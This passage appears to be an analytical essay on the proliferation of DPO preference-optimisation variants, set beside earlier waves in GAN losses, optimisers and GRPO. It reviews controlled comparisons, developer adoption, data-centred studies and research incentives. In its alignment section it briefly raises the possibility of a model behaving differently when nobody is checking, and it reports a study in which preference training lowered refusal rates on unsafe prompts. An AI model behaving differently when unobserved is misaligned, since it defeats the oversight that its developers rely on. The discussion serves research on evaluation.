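An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) listed more than a hundred optimisers and tested 15 on eight problems, from a simple artificial function to predicting the text of *War and Peace*. It tested each one with four tuning budgets, ranging from one run to 75, and four learning-rate schedules. No optimiser was clearly best across the 53,760 runs. Adam was still competitive, and trying several optimisers with their default settings worked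 about as well as tuning one of them.

Schmidt and colleagues concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and urged researchers to look for structurally new methods instead of small improvements. Five years later, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether newer methods were better at training language models from scratch. They compared AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

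Papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW baseline could double its speed on a small model, enough to cancel a claimed twofold gain. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. They call fair tuning in optimiser research "still not the norm, but rather the exception".

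Some of the new methods did help, however. Muon and other optimisers that work on whole weight matrices were consistently faster than those that scale each entry separately. The speedup shrank from about 1.3 or 1.4 times at the smallest model size to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, which still means about 9% fewer training tokens for the same result. The developers of the large model Kimi K2 adopted a version of Muon. A study from the same period ranked two other optimisers above Muon, probably because it used smaller batches, so the ranking isn't settled.

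The optimiser wave therefore ended differently from the metric-learning wave. Most of the claimed gains shrank under fair tuning, but a useful family of methods still emerged after a careful benchmark had found no winner. A null result for the DPO losses of 2024 is likewise weak evidence about a loss with a different structure.

### GRPO variants

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, attracted its own wave in 2025 and 2026. It gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

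$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets -0.58.

The formula is easy to edit. Dr. GRPO removes the division, which changes the advantages to 0.75 and -0.25, and it also changes how the loss handles length. MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median for very small groups. GSPO keeps the advantage the same but measures changes in probability for whole answers instead of single tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two of five parts changed. However, its table lists three changes for DAPO.

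As with DPO, the variants address specific problems. GSPO is meant for models that use only some of their parts to process each token, where small updates can change which parts they use. S-GRPO rewards a model for stopping early once it has the right answer, and reportedly shortens outputs by 35% to 61% without losing accuracy. If that holds up, it is useful in practice even if benchmark scores don't improve.

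Controlled evidence on these variants is much thinner than for DPO. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compared methods by how often at least one of *k* attempts solved a problem. Averaged over nine values of *k* from 1 to 256, DAPO scored 87.8% on one benchmark and Dr. GRPO 89.3%. The paper reports that its own modification added 1.3 points to DAPO's score and 2.0 to Dr. GRPO's, which is about as large as the 1.5-point gap between the two existing methods. The comparison is also not neutral, because the team that ran it was promoting its own method.

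Li also tested GSPO and a variant called CISPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model solved 39.6% of the GSM8K problems after training with GSPO and 5.2% after training with CISPO, both far behind the version of GRPO that beat DPO. The CISPO score was even below the 31.2% that the model had scored before training, which Li calls a pathological failure. The experiment doesn't rank the methods fairly, because the GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints saved after the first pass over the data, and the small Qwen models lack the routing between parts that GSPO was designed for.

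### How close GRPO is to DPO

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is a form of DPO that generates its own comparisons. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and let *p* be the share of right answers in a group. Leaving aside length and the limits that GRPO sets on each update, the advantages combine to give this gradient:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big)$$

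The two terms in the bracket are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The factor in front is 0.43 in the example with one right answer in four, 0.5 if half the answers are right, and zero if all are right or all are wrong. DPO's gradient is also a positive weight multiplied by a difference, in its case between the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the same relation for right-or-wrong rewards and updates without limits.

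If GRPO works mainly by comparing answers to the same prompt, two answers should be enough. Wu and colleagues report that GRPO with two answers per prompt achieved 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, in 21% of the training time.

They also show that with groups of two, an answer's advantage, averaged over many groups, is its reward minus the model's overall success rate. Dr. GRPO gives the same value in a large group, because it subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Groups of two were meant to save computation and Dr. GRPO to remove a bias, but they produce the same advantages on average.

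Gaikwad concludes the opposite, that GRPO is fundamentally different from DPO. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as equivalent. In Gaikwad's counterexample, the weight on a pair changes with the rest of the group, so the objectives are not equivalent by Gaikwad's definition, but the pair still pushes the model in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues attribute the differences between GRPO and DPO mainly to GRPO's use of newly written answers. GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters therefore barely contradicts them, though Li considers it a partial contradiction.

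Methods other than GRPO also overlap in this way. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) shows that two recent algorithms can each be written as REINFORCE, a much older reinforcement learning method, plus a penalty or similar constraint.

### Which causes the waves share

The table sets out how far each suspected cause was present:

| Wave | Cheap training runs | One cheap benchmark | Short formula to edit | Review that values novelty |
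|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO variants | Yes | Largely, AlpacaEval 2 | Yes | Yes |
| GAN losses | Yes, on small images | Largely, FID or a similar score | Yes | Yes |
| Metric learning | Yes | Three standard image collections | Yes | Yes |
| Optimisers | Only on small problems | No | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO variants | Less so | No, several mathematics tests | Yes | For papers sent to conferences |

A wave of similar methods can occur without a single cheap benchmark. Researchers proposed more than a hundred optimisers while testing them on many different tasks. Very low cost doesn't seem to be necessary either, because GRPO also had many variants, even though a GRPO run took about eight times as much GPU time as a DPO run in Li's experiments. But many groups could still afford GRPO, and none of the five cases shows what would happen if each run cost a million dollars.

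Every wave in the table had a short formula. This is weak evidence that a wave needs one, because the cases were chosen for their resemblance to DPO. A fair test would start from a list of influential methods, including some with long and complicated training procedures, and count the variants of each.

Reviewers already favored novelty before DPO appeared in May 2023, so that preference can't explain why the variants began when they did. DPO and the public models, data and code that followed it explain the timing better. The preference could still have influenced how researchers used the method and these resources, for example by making a new loss more attractive than a study of DPO's.

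In every wave where researchers carefully re-tested the methods, they also found weak baselines. These came from copied scores in metric learning, from a copied learning rate in optimiser research, and partly from a copied beta in DPO research.

### How selection can lower standards without intent

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, describe how incentives could produce weak baselines without dishonesty. They simulate competing laboratories that test mostly false hypotheses. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. Positive results are easier to publish, and laboratories that publish more are more likely to have their methods copied and to have students who start their own laboratories.

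Effort can fall without anyone deciding to be less careful. Suppose half of all research groups tune their baselines carefully and publish two papers a year, while the other half tune less carefully and publish four. If new groups inherit these habits and arise in proportion to publications, the less careful groups make up 67% of the next generation, 80% of the one after and 89% of the third. Each group may still sincerely believe in the methods it was taught.

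In the simulation, selection for output reduced effort and raised the share of published findings that were false. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

The DPO case meets several of the model's conditions. Publications matter for careers in machine learning, and a fair comparison takes far more runs than a minimal one. Groups copy one another's settings and code, and reviewers can rarely retrain a baseline to check it. These conditions make a false gain easier to publish and pass on.

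The model's timescale fits the DPO variants poorly. Selection in the model works through students who start new laboratories, which takes years, but most of the variants appeared within about two years of the original paper. Selection may have lowered standards for baselines long before 2023, or it may work faster when researchers copy the format of a successful paper. Either way, it would explain why so many comparisons were weak. It wouldn't explain why people chose to work on DPO's loss, because the laboratories in the model don't choose between crowded and neglected topics.

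The model also rewards a laboratory for publishing, whether or not anyone finds the work useful. Real researchers also gain from being right, through citations, job offers and the success of systems built on their work. Showing that selection operated on DPO research would require evidence that groups that used weaker baselines published more and that others then adopted their habits.

### What the rival explanations predict

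If DPO's real defects drove the wave of variants, work on each defect should have slowed once a fix tested well, and losses that fixed a defect should have produced better models. An explanation based on incentives predicts neither. The evidence is mixed. Most variants address a documented weakness, and length normalisation helped in one controlled study. But pointwise losses, which directly counter the fall in the chosen response's probability, did worse than DPO in models with 8 billion parameters. Researchers also kept proposing ways to distinguish clear preferences from slight ones even after ten such methods existed.

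Simultaneous discovery would lead teams unaware of each other's work to publish nearly identical methods within a few months of one another. The repetition should then fade as the first versions become known. The shared names are slight evidence of simultaneous discovery, since a team that knew of an existing CPO or SPO would probably have picked another name. Simultaneous discovery explains later papers less well, such as RePO, whose hinge loss came almost two years after SLiC-HF's.

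Ordinary exploration after a breakthrough would also produce many small attempts. Nobody knows in advance which change will matter, and the optimiser wave shows that a crowded search can eventually find something. If researchers were exploring, we would expect a burst of varied attempts, then a decline as they dropped the ideas that failed. The sharp drop after 2024 in Gaikwad's list of methods fits this, but incentives could produce the same curve if researchers left for a newer topic such as GRPO.

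The exploration and incentive accounts differ more clearly in what they predict about failures. Exploration helps a field only if people report the ideas that didn't work. Many variants scored below DPO in Li's comparison, yet most papers that introduced a variant claimed an improvement. Li's untuned settings explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that researchers dropped variants that didn't beat DPO, or kept tuning them until they did, and both are easier to explain if a paper needs a gain to be published. Of these predictions, this one gives the incentive account its best evidence, but a researcher who only wanted a better loss would also set aside the variants that didn't work.

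Student training could also account for many variants. By changing a loss, a new student can learn to read a derivation, modify code and run experiments within a few weeks. If training were the main purpose, most variants should come from students on their first projects, and the number of variants should follow the intake of new students more closely than the rewards for publishing. There should also be many more replications, because repeating a published comparison teaches nearly the same skills. Someone could test whether most variants came from new students by matching each variant's first author to the year they began their doctorate.

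These explanations can all be partly true of the same paper. A student may notice a real defect, fix it at the same time as another team, learn a lot from the work, and submit it because the scores went up.

### What is known about authors' motives

The closest thing to testimony comes from researchers who watched a wave of similar methods or measured its results. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, attribute the abundance of GAN methods to practical success combined with the lack of a good measure of failure. Schmidt and colleagues write that hype occasionally drives which optimisers are considered state of the art. Lambert remembers 2024 as an exciting year for DPO methods, which suggests that researchers were motivated more by curiosity than by calculation.

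None of these accounts is based on a survey asking authors why they chose their topic. The controlled comparisons of DPO losses measured models, so they provide no evidence about motives either. The claim that incentives caused the wave therefore rests on circumstantial evidence, mainly the weak baselines and the shortage of published failures.

A survey could ask authors how many losses they tried before the one they published, and what they would have worked on if a careful re-test had counted as much as a new method towards a degree or a job. Their answers might flatter them, so it would help to check what they did as well. If teams that never submitted their variants to a conference tuned DPO just as poorly and also reported only gains, conference review could not be the main reason for these practices.

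## What developers adopted, and whether the wave was good research

Model developers have little reason to adopt a new loss if plain DPO works just as well, so their technical reports are a test of the variants that doesn't depend on conference review. Many developers used DPO, and a few ideas from the variants lasted, but few of the named losses became standard.

### What the technical reports document

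Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct among the models trained with DPO. NVIDIA also used DPO, for a model with 340 billion parameters. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA added an SFT term to the DPO loss because the preference data came from other models and the policy could drift away from that data. It then switched to its own loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization. DPO uses only which response won, but NVIDIA also had a reward model's scores for both responses, so the new loss trains the policy's margin between them to match the gap in their scores. Three rounds of training with this loss produced the final model. A DPO variant therefore did reach a flagship model, but it was one that NVIDIA's own staff had developed.

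The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 later that year. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes its preference tuning, in which most of the effort went into the data. Strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The institute then trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

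Lambert names four developers that still used DPO or a close relative in 2025. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) has a preference-training stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. Hugging Face applied preference training to reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer, for SmolLM 3. Lambert lists this as DPO, but Hugging Face identified the loss in its announcement as Anchored Preference Optimization, the family that includes APO-Zero.

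Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, put several losses into one formula for its LFM2 models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,\omega\, f(\Delta - \gamma) + \lambda\, g(\delta)\,\big]$$

averaged over all pairs, with γ here standing for a target margin. Δ is the difference between the two implicit rewards after dividing each by the length of its response, and δ is the same difference after passing each through the logistic function. With ω at 1, λ and γ at 0 and a log-logistic *f*, the formula becomes length-normalized DPO. With ω at 0, λ at 1 and *g* left linear, it becomes a length-normalized APO-Zero. Lambert reports that Liquid AI used the DPO version before a final round of reinforcement learning.

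Dividing by length makes the margin much smaller for the same beta. In the coffee stain example, training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 over 100 tokens and lowered the rejected one's by 1 over 150, so Δ is 0.027 times beta. A beta of 0.1 then gives a margin of 0.003, compared with 0.3 under the original DPO loss, and a beta of 5 gives 0.13. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained Olmo 3's SFT model on its public preference data with a beta of 5. Under the original loss, the example pair would then have a margin of 15 and almost no gradient, so this recipe probably divides by length too.

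Lambert's fourth case is Nemotron 3, in which NVIDIA combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a pointwise loss that labels each response good or bad. NVIDIA's reports document the combination more narrowly, in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for a model that also handles images, video and audio. NVIDIA sampled answers to visual questions, labelled them by whether they were correct, and trained on them before four stages of reinforcement learning. For the text model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a main sequence of SFT, GRPO on tasks with checkable answers, RLHF, and more GRPO.

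NVIDIA's later models moved further from DPO. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a stage in which a student model learns from several specialised teachers while writing its own responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports using mainly RLHF to train the teacher for chat and human preferences.

| Model | Date | Main preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2024 | DPO |
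| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | DPO with an SFT term, then NVIDIA's own variant |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO |
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | Anchored Preference Optimization |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak model |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalized DPO |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | DPO with BCO, then reinforcement learning |
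| Nemotron 3.5 | October 2026 | RLHF for the chat teacher |

The list contains developers who publish their methods, and Lambert chose several of the entries because they used DPO, so it can't show what share of all developers used DPO. Adoption is also weak evidence that a loss is better, since a team may keep whichever loss its code already supports.

### Which ideas from the variants survived

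Length normalization has lasted best. SimPO made it popular in May 2024. Two months later, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) applied it to DPO without SimPO's other changes and found that the resulting answers were on average 15.9% shorter than standard DPO's, with no apparent loss of quality. SimPO's answers were 22.9% shorter. Zhao and colleagues also found that normalization shortened answers at every beta they tried.

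Developers did not adopt SimPO's other two changes, which were removing the reference model and adding a target margin. LFM2 keeps the reference model. LFM2's formula allows a target margin, but the DPO version sets it to zero, and Zhao and colleagues saw no gain from adjusting the margin once they had tuned beta.

Developers also kept the SFT term on the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses it together with length normalization to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 preference pairs with LoRA. Without the normalization, the model could satisfy the pairs about writing style just by changing the length of its answers. A researcher who knows the variants can choose one that suits a flaw in the data, even if none is best in general.

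Some problems that the variants addressed have reappeared in reinforcement learning. During RLHF for Nemotron 3 Nano, responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, and verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. The diagnosis of the length problem was therefore useful beyond DPO, although the fix for GRPO looks quite different.

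### What is unknown about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish training recipes for their current flagship models in this detail. OpenAI documented its use of PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, and in December 2024 it added DPO to its fine-tuning service for customers. Offering DPO shows that OpenAI had a working implementation and thought customers would want it, but not that OpenAI used DPO to train its own flagship models.

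Silence doesn't show the opposite either, because a company could use length-normalized DPO in an early stage, or a private variant, and never mention it. Lambert observes that DPO rarely comes up at the frontier and thinks most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, but he doesn't work for these companies, so this is an informed guess.

### Lambert's assessment in 2026

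Lambert repeats in his lecture that the algorithm "matters far less than the base model and the data", and adds that many papers still proposed minor algorithmic tweaks. He calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models, but may help less in cleaner recipes.

His textbook attributes the lower ceiling to DPO learning from responses that other models or earlier versions wrote, while reinforcement learning scores what the current model writes. Several controlled studies put DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. But DPO lets a team test a new dataset quickly, which can make it the better choice if data matter more than the algorithm.

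NVIDIA's RLHF run gives an idea of how much compute it takes to reach the higher ceiling. At every training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. A generative reward model with 235 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it scores two responses, compared each response with the next one, and the last with the first. This took 2,048 comparisons per step, and comparing every pair would have taken 15,360. By contrast, *WildTrace* trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with DPO on eight GPUs.

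What developers adopted fits Lambert's view but doesn't prove it. NVIDIA changed its data, its model architecture and its algorithm between 2024 and 2026, so nobody can attribute the improvement to the switch from DPO. Geng and colleagues provide better evidence that data matter more, because they changed the preference data while keeping the DPO loss, the prompts and the starting model the same.

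### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues asked whether a model can learn from answers worse than its own. They took UltraFeedback, removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained two Llama models on what remained. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 57.8 | 63.9 |
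| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Both models got worse when trained to imitate the weaker answers, but improved slightly when trained to prefer those answers over even weaker ones. Under what Geng and colleagues call the delta learning hypothesis, a model can learn more from the difference in quality between two responses than from either response alone.

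A second experiment measured quality by counting bold section headings. The 3B model normally wrote 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the model wrote 6.1, so the direction of the preference caused the change.

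They then replaced Tülu 3's preference data. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge. Writing responses this way took about 6% of the original computation. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu 3 SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original data. With pairs from the next two smaller Qwen models, the average reached only 59.3.

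Models trained on those two Qwen datasets scored 36.1% and 15.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a difference of 20 points. In the largest controlled comparison, tuned pairwise losses differed by at most 1.4 points on the same benchmark. The starting models were different, and style affects AlpacaEval 2 scores, but a gap this large makes it hard to argue that the loss deserved most of the attention.

The size of the quality gap also mattered. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the gap widened, then levelled off once GPT-4o rated the chosen responses about 0.55 points higher than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. Training made the model worse in two pairings, where the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from either the 32-billion-parameter or the 14-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses became less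 probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were better than its own.

They also prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. Write α for how closely a classifier points in the true direction, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The student improves, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

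$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

where α₀ belongs to the student, the other two belong to the teachers that supply chosen and rejected labels, and *s* measures how far the difference between the teachers shares the student's errors. Take a student with an α of 0.8, which classifies 80% of points correctly, and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, which manage 67% and 60%. The useful signal is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. In high dimensions, *s* is usually close to zero because unrelated errors rarely point the same way, so the two weaker teachers can still improve the student. Language models are not linear classifiers, and the theorem doesn't predict how large the gain will be.

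### What research taste means

Research taste is skill at judging in advance which problems are worth working on. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had worked at Bell Labs for 30 years, argued in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, that people who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. He excluded problems like time travel because an important problem needs a reasonable line of attack as well as large consequences.

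John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, gave similar advice in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), where he wrote that choosing the right problem matters more than technical skill. He also thought an incremental method should justify its complexity, so a small gain is worth having only if the method takes a few lines of code. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has written that judgement about which projects to choose develops slowly because the feedback takes months.

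DPO variants do well on two of these standards. Any researcher with a GPU had a workable approach, and changing one line of code is about as simple as a method can be. Whether the problem was important enough is harder to settle. Critics have to defend four claims: the expected gain was small, researchers could have known this at the time, better projects required no more resources, and researchers were free to choose them.

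### Whether another loss was likely to help

The controlled comparisons found that most variants gained little over tuned DPO. But a project with a small average gain can still be worthwhile if it requires few resources and occasionally produces something valuable. Length normalization and the SFT term were both valuable results.

At the earlier estimate of $1,080 for a minimal 8B project, training fifty variants would cost $54,000, not much more than the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues alone. The researchers' time cost more than the training. If each paper took three researchers four months, fifty papers took 50 person-years, which is a lot for two or three lasting ideas, though the researchers also learned how to train models.

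The expected gain from trying a new variant also fell as more were published. The first loss to correct for length only had to beat DPO, but later ones also had to beat the earlier corrections, on benchmarks that could barely separate them. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which adapts the reward margin, treats length normalization as a stability technique rather than its main contribution. It reports gains over DPO and SimPO in a comparison without length normalization. This isolates the effect of the adaptive margin, but developers would want to know what it adds to the best available combination of techniques.

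### What researchers could have known, and when

It would be unfair to judge a paper from early 2024 by an experiment from 2025. The main evidence became available in this order:

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Re-tests of GAN losses, metric-learning losses and optimisers found that many claimed gains shrank or depended on the task |
| May 2024 | Meng and colleagues reported that many variants showed no advantage over DPO |
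| June 2024 | Ivison and colleagues found that better preference data helped more than the choice of algorithm |
| October 2024 | Zhao and colleagues found that most components of the variants added little |
| February 2025 | Gorbatovski and colleagues found tuned pairwise losses about equally good |
| July 2025 | Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3's data with pairs from small models |

The earlier waves should have made researchers cautious, but they couldn't show that DPO's loss was already good. Nobody had yet compared the proposed fixes, so starting a new variant in January 2024 was a reasonable bet.

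By the summer of 2024, the bet looked worse, but papers take months to write. *AlphaDPO* appeared in the same month as Zhao and colleagues' comparison, so those results can't have influenced the decision to start it. Lambert's present confidence is also partly hindsight, since the three works his textbook cites for the claim that the algorithm matters less than the model and data all date from between October 2024 and February 2025.

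The criticism is strongest for projects that began after February 2025. If Gaikwad's list is representative, there were far fewer of these, but they have not stopped. *BA-DPO*, a bias-adjusted version of DPO, appeared in September 2026. A late variant can still be worthwhile if it targets a failure that the comparisons didn't measure, but by then a paper needed to show that the failure mattered before proposing a repair.

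### Four uses for ten training runs

In mid-2024, ten DPO runs on an 8B model cost about $1,080. A group with that budget could have tried another loss, studied likelihood displacement, compared existing losses, or varied the preference data.

| Project | A possible use of the ten runs | What a good result would give others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more loss | Nine settings of the new loss and one DPO run | A possible small gain | The best of nine settings looks better by chance |
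| Likelihood displacement | Five kinds of preference pair, two runs each, tracking where the lost probability goes | A way to predict and prevent a failure | The effect may be harmless on ordinary data |
| Controlled comparison | Five settings each for DPO and one published loss | A check on a published claim | Too few runs to establish that two losses are equal |
| Preference data | Five datasets, two settings each | A better or cheaper dataset | The result may not carry over to other models |

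A comparison on AlpacaEval 2 with a standard error of 0.8 points per score has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.2 points. Ten runs could therefore be enough to test SimPO's claimed lead of 6.4 points, but not a lead of one point. A data study is easier to do well with ten runs because its effects can be much larger. For example, a few runs are enough to detect a 20-point difference between two datasets.

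Delta Learning shows how widely the cost of such a study can vary. Its opening experiment trained two models with two methods each, which took four main runs and would cost less than $450 at the same prices. Training on all 21 Qwen pairings would cost roughly $10,000, allowing for the larger number of prompts. A small group could have produced the first result and left the rest to someone with a larger budget.

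Work on displacement can help developers identify data that could make a model unsafe, which a one-point gain in win rate can't do. Razin and colleagues found in *Unintentional Unalignment* (October 2024) that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals over others, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses the model represents in very similar ways, and removing those pairs reduced it.

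Comparing the average variant with Delta Learning or *Unintentional Unalignment* would still be unfair, because both are among the best papers of their kind. The average data study may be no better than the average paper proposing a new loss. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing prompts by their preference variance. To measure it, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each answer would beat each of the others. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half. The squared distance is about 0.20 for two answers whose rewards differ by 3, and less than 0.001 for two whose rewards differ by 0.1.

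Guo and colleagues found that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. If that holds generally, it could save most of the cost of annotation. However, they measured success on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-Auto, so their study has the same weakness as many papers on losses. Their theorem is also limited, because its upper bound on DPO's gradient grows with the cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold lowers the bound only tenfold. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a large gradient improves the model.

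By mid-2024, researchers could therefore have done a better project with similar resources, and Ivison and colleagues' results suggested that it should study data. It was harder to see which question about data to ask, because most researchers assumed that training needs answers better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues became interested only after a pilot experiment contradicted this assumption.

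### How free authors were to choose

Students often work on problems their supervisors have funding for, and the need for accepted papers pushed them towards new methods. A student with one GPU and a year left in a degree may have known that a data study would be more useful but, given those limits, chosen a new loss as the safer project.

Senior researchers had more freedom. They could propose topics, share compute between students, and put their names on a comparison of methods without worrying about getting a first job. If the wave was a failure of judgement, they and the people who designed the incentives are more responsible for it than first authors. This conclusion is based on the positions people held, not on evidence about their motives.

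### What can be said for the wave

DPO made it easier for students and small groups to enter the field. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, for example, needed only a small model, a few hundred pairs and a rank-8 adapter.

Open recipes also serve research on other subjects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether text about AI systems in a model's initial training data makes the model more or less aligned. To get realistic assistants for this test, it followed Olmo 3's recipe with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but left out reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* used the same family of models for an unrelated study. But these benefits come from DPO, public data and open code, so the field would have had nearly all of them with DPO and only three variants.

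Even failed attempts to improve the loss can be useful. Dozens of them make it more credible that the loss was not the bottleneck, and they gave the controlled comparisons published losses to test. But the best of those comparisons needed only eight losses, and few variant papers reported a failure.

The theoretical results have held up better than many of the reported scores. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that a large number of these methods amount to training a classifier. The policy and the reference model imply a probability that the chosen response is the better one, and each method compares this probability with a target label. Using a label of 1 with the standard cross-entropy loss gives DPO, while a label below 1 allows for doubt about the annotation. Researchers can therefore use existing statistical results on classification instead of inventing another loss. Geng and colleagues' proof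 also uses a simplified form of the SimPO loss, so a variant can be useful to theory even if few developers adopt it in full.

### Whether helpfulness gains bear on alignment

Many variant papers describe their subject as alignment, but a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 means that a language model judge preferred more of the tested model's answers. A loss could raise the win rate without changing whether the model refuses dangerous requests, admits uncertainty or behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

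Work on these variants is plausibly relevant to safety, because developers use preference training for safety as well as helpfulness. A loss that helps a model learn more from each pair should also help it learn more from pairs about honesty or harm. Researchers with that aim would naturally train on such pairs and measure honesty or harm directly. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* came closer than most by testing safety and helpfulness on prompts and answers from a different source than the training data.

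Two of the experiments above also suggest that more effective preference training isn't always safer. One model, trained on correct labels, learned a preference for headings so strongly that it wrote 81 per answer, which nobody who preferred three headings to two had wanted. In the refusal experiment, the labels were also sensible, but training made unsafe answers more likely. Both failures concern how a model generalises from a preference, which is a central question for alignment. A helpfulness benchmark would probably penalise the excess headings but could miss the increase in unsafe answers.

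Research on losses was therefore relevant to alignment when it studied how preference training changes a model's behaviour outside the training pairs. A two-point gain in helpfulness without that measurement is better described as product improvement, which can be worthwhile but needs a different justification.

### Checks before starting

A researcher who is considering a change to a training method could test the idea cheaply before committing months to it:

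- Show that the defect causes harm. Measure it in an ordinary DPO run, then see whether runs with more of the defect produce worse models. If the fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't predict anything that matters, preventing it is unlikely to help.
- Tune the baseline before writing the new loss. For DPO, this means trying betas well below 0.1 and more than one pass over the data. The apparent problem may disappear.
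- Write the new loss as a function of the margin and compare it with the losses in Hugging Face's library. If only a constant differs, try to get the same effect by changing a setting of the existing loss.
- Work out the smallest gain the experiment could detect. If a realistic gain is one point and the budget can detect only three, choose a question with a larger effect or a cheaper measurement.
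- Hold the loss fixed and change the data. Two or three runs may show that the data move the score far more, in which case they are the better subject.
- Decide what a null result would be worth. A project that is useful only if the new method wins gives its authors a strong reason to keep tuning until it does.
- For work presented as alignment research, name the behaviour that should change, such as refusals or false claims, and measure it in the first experiment.
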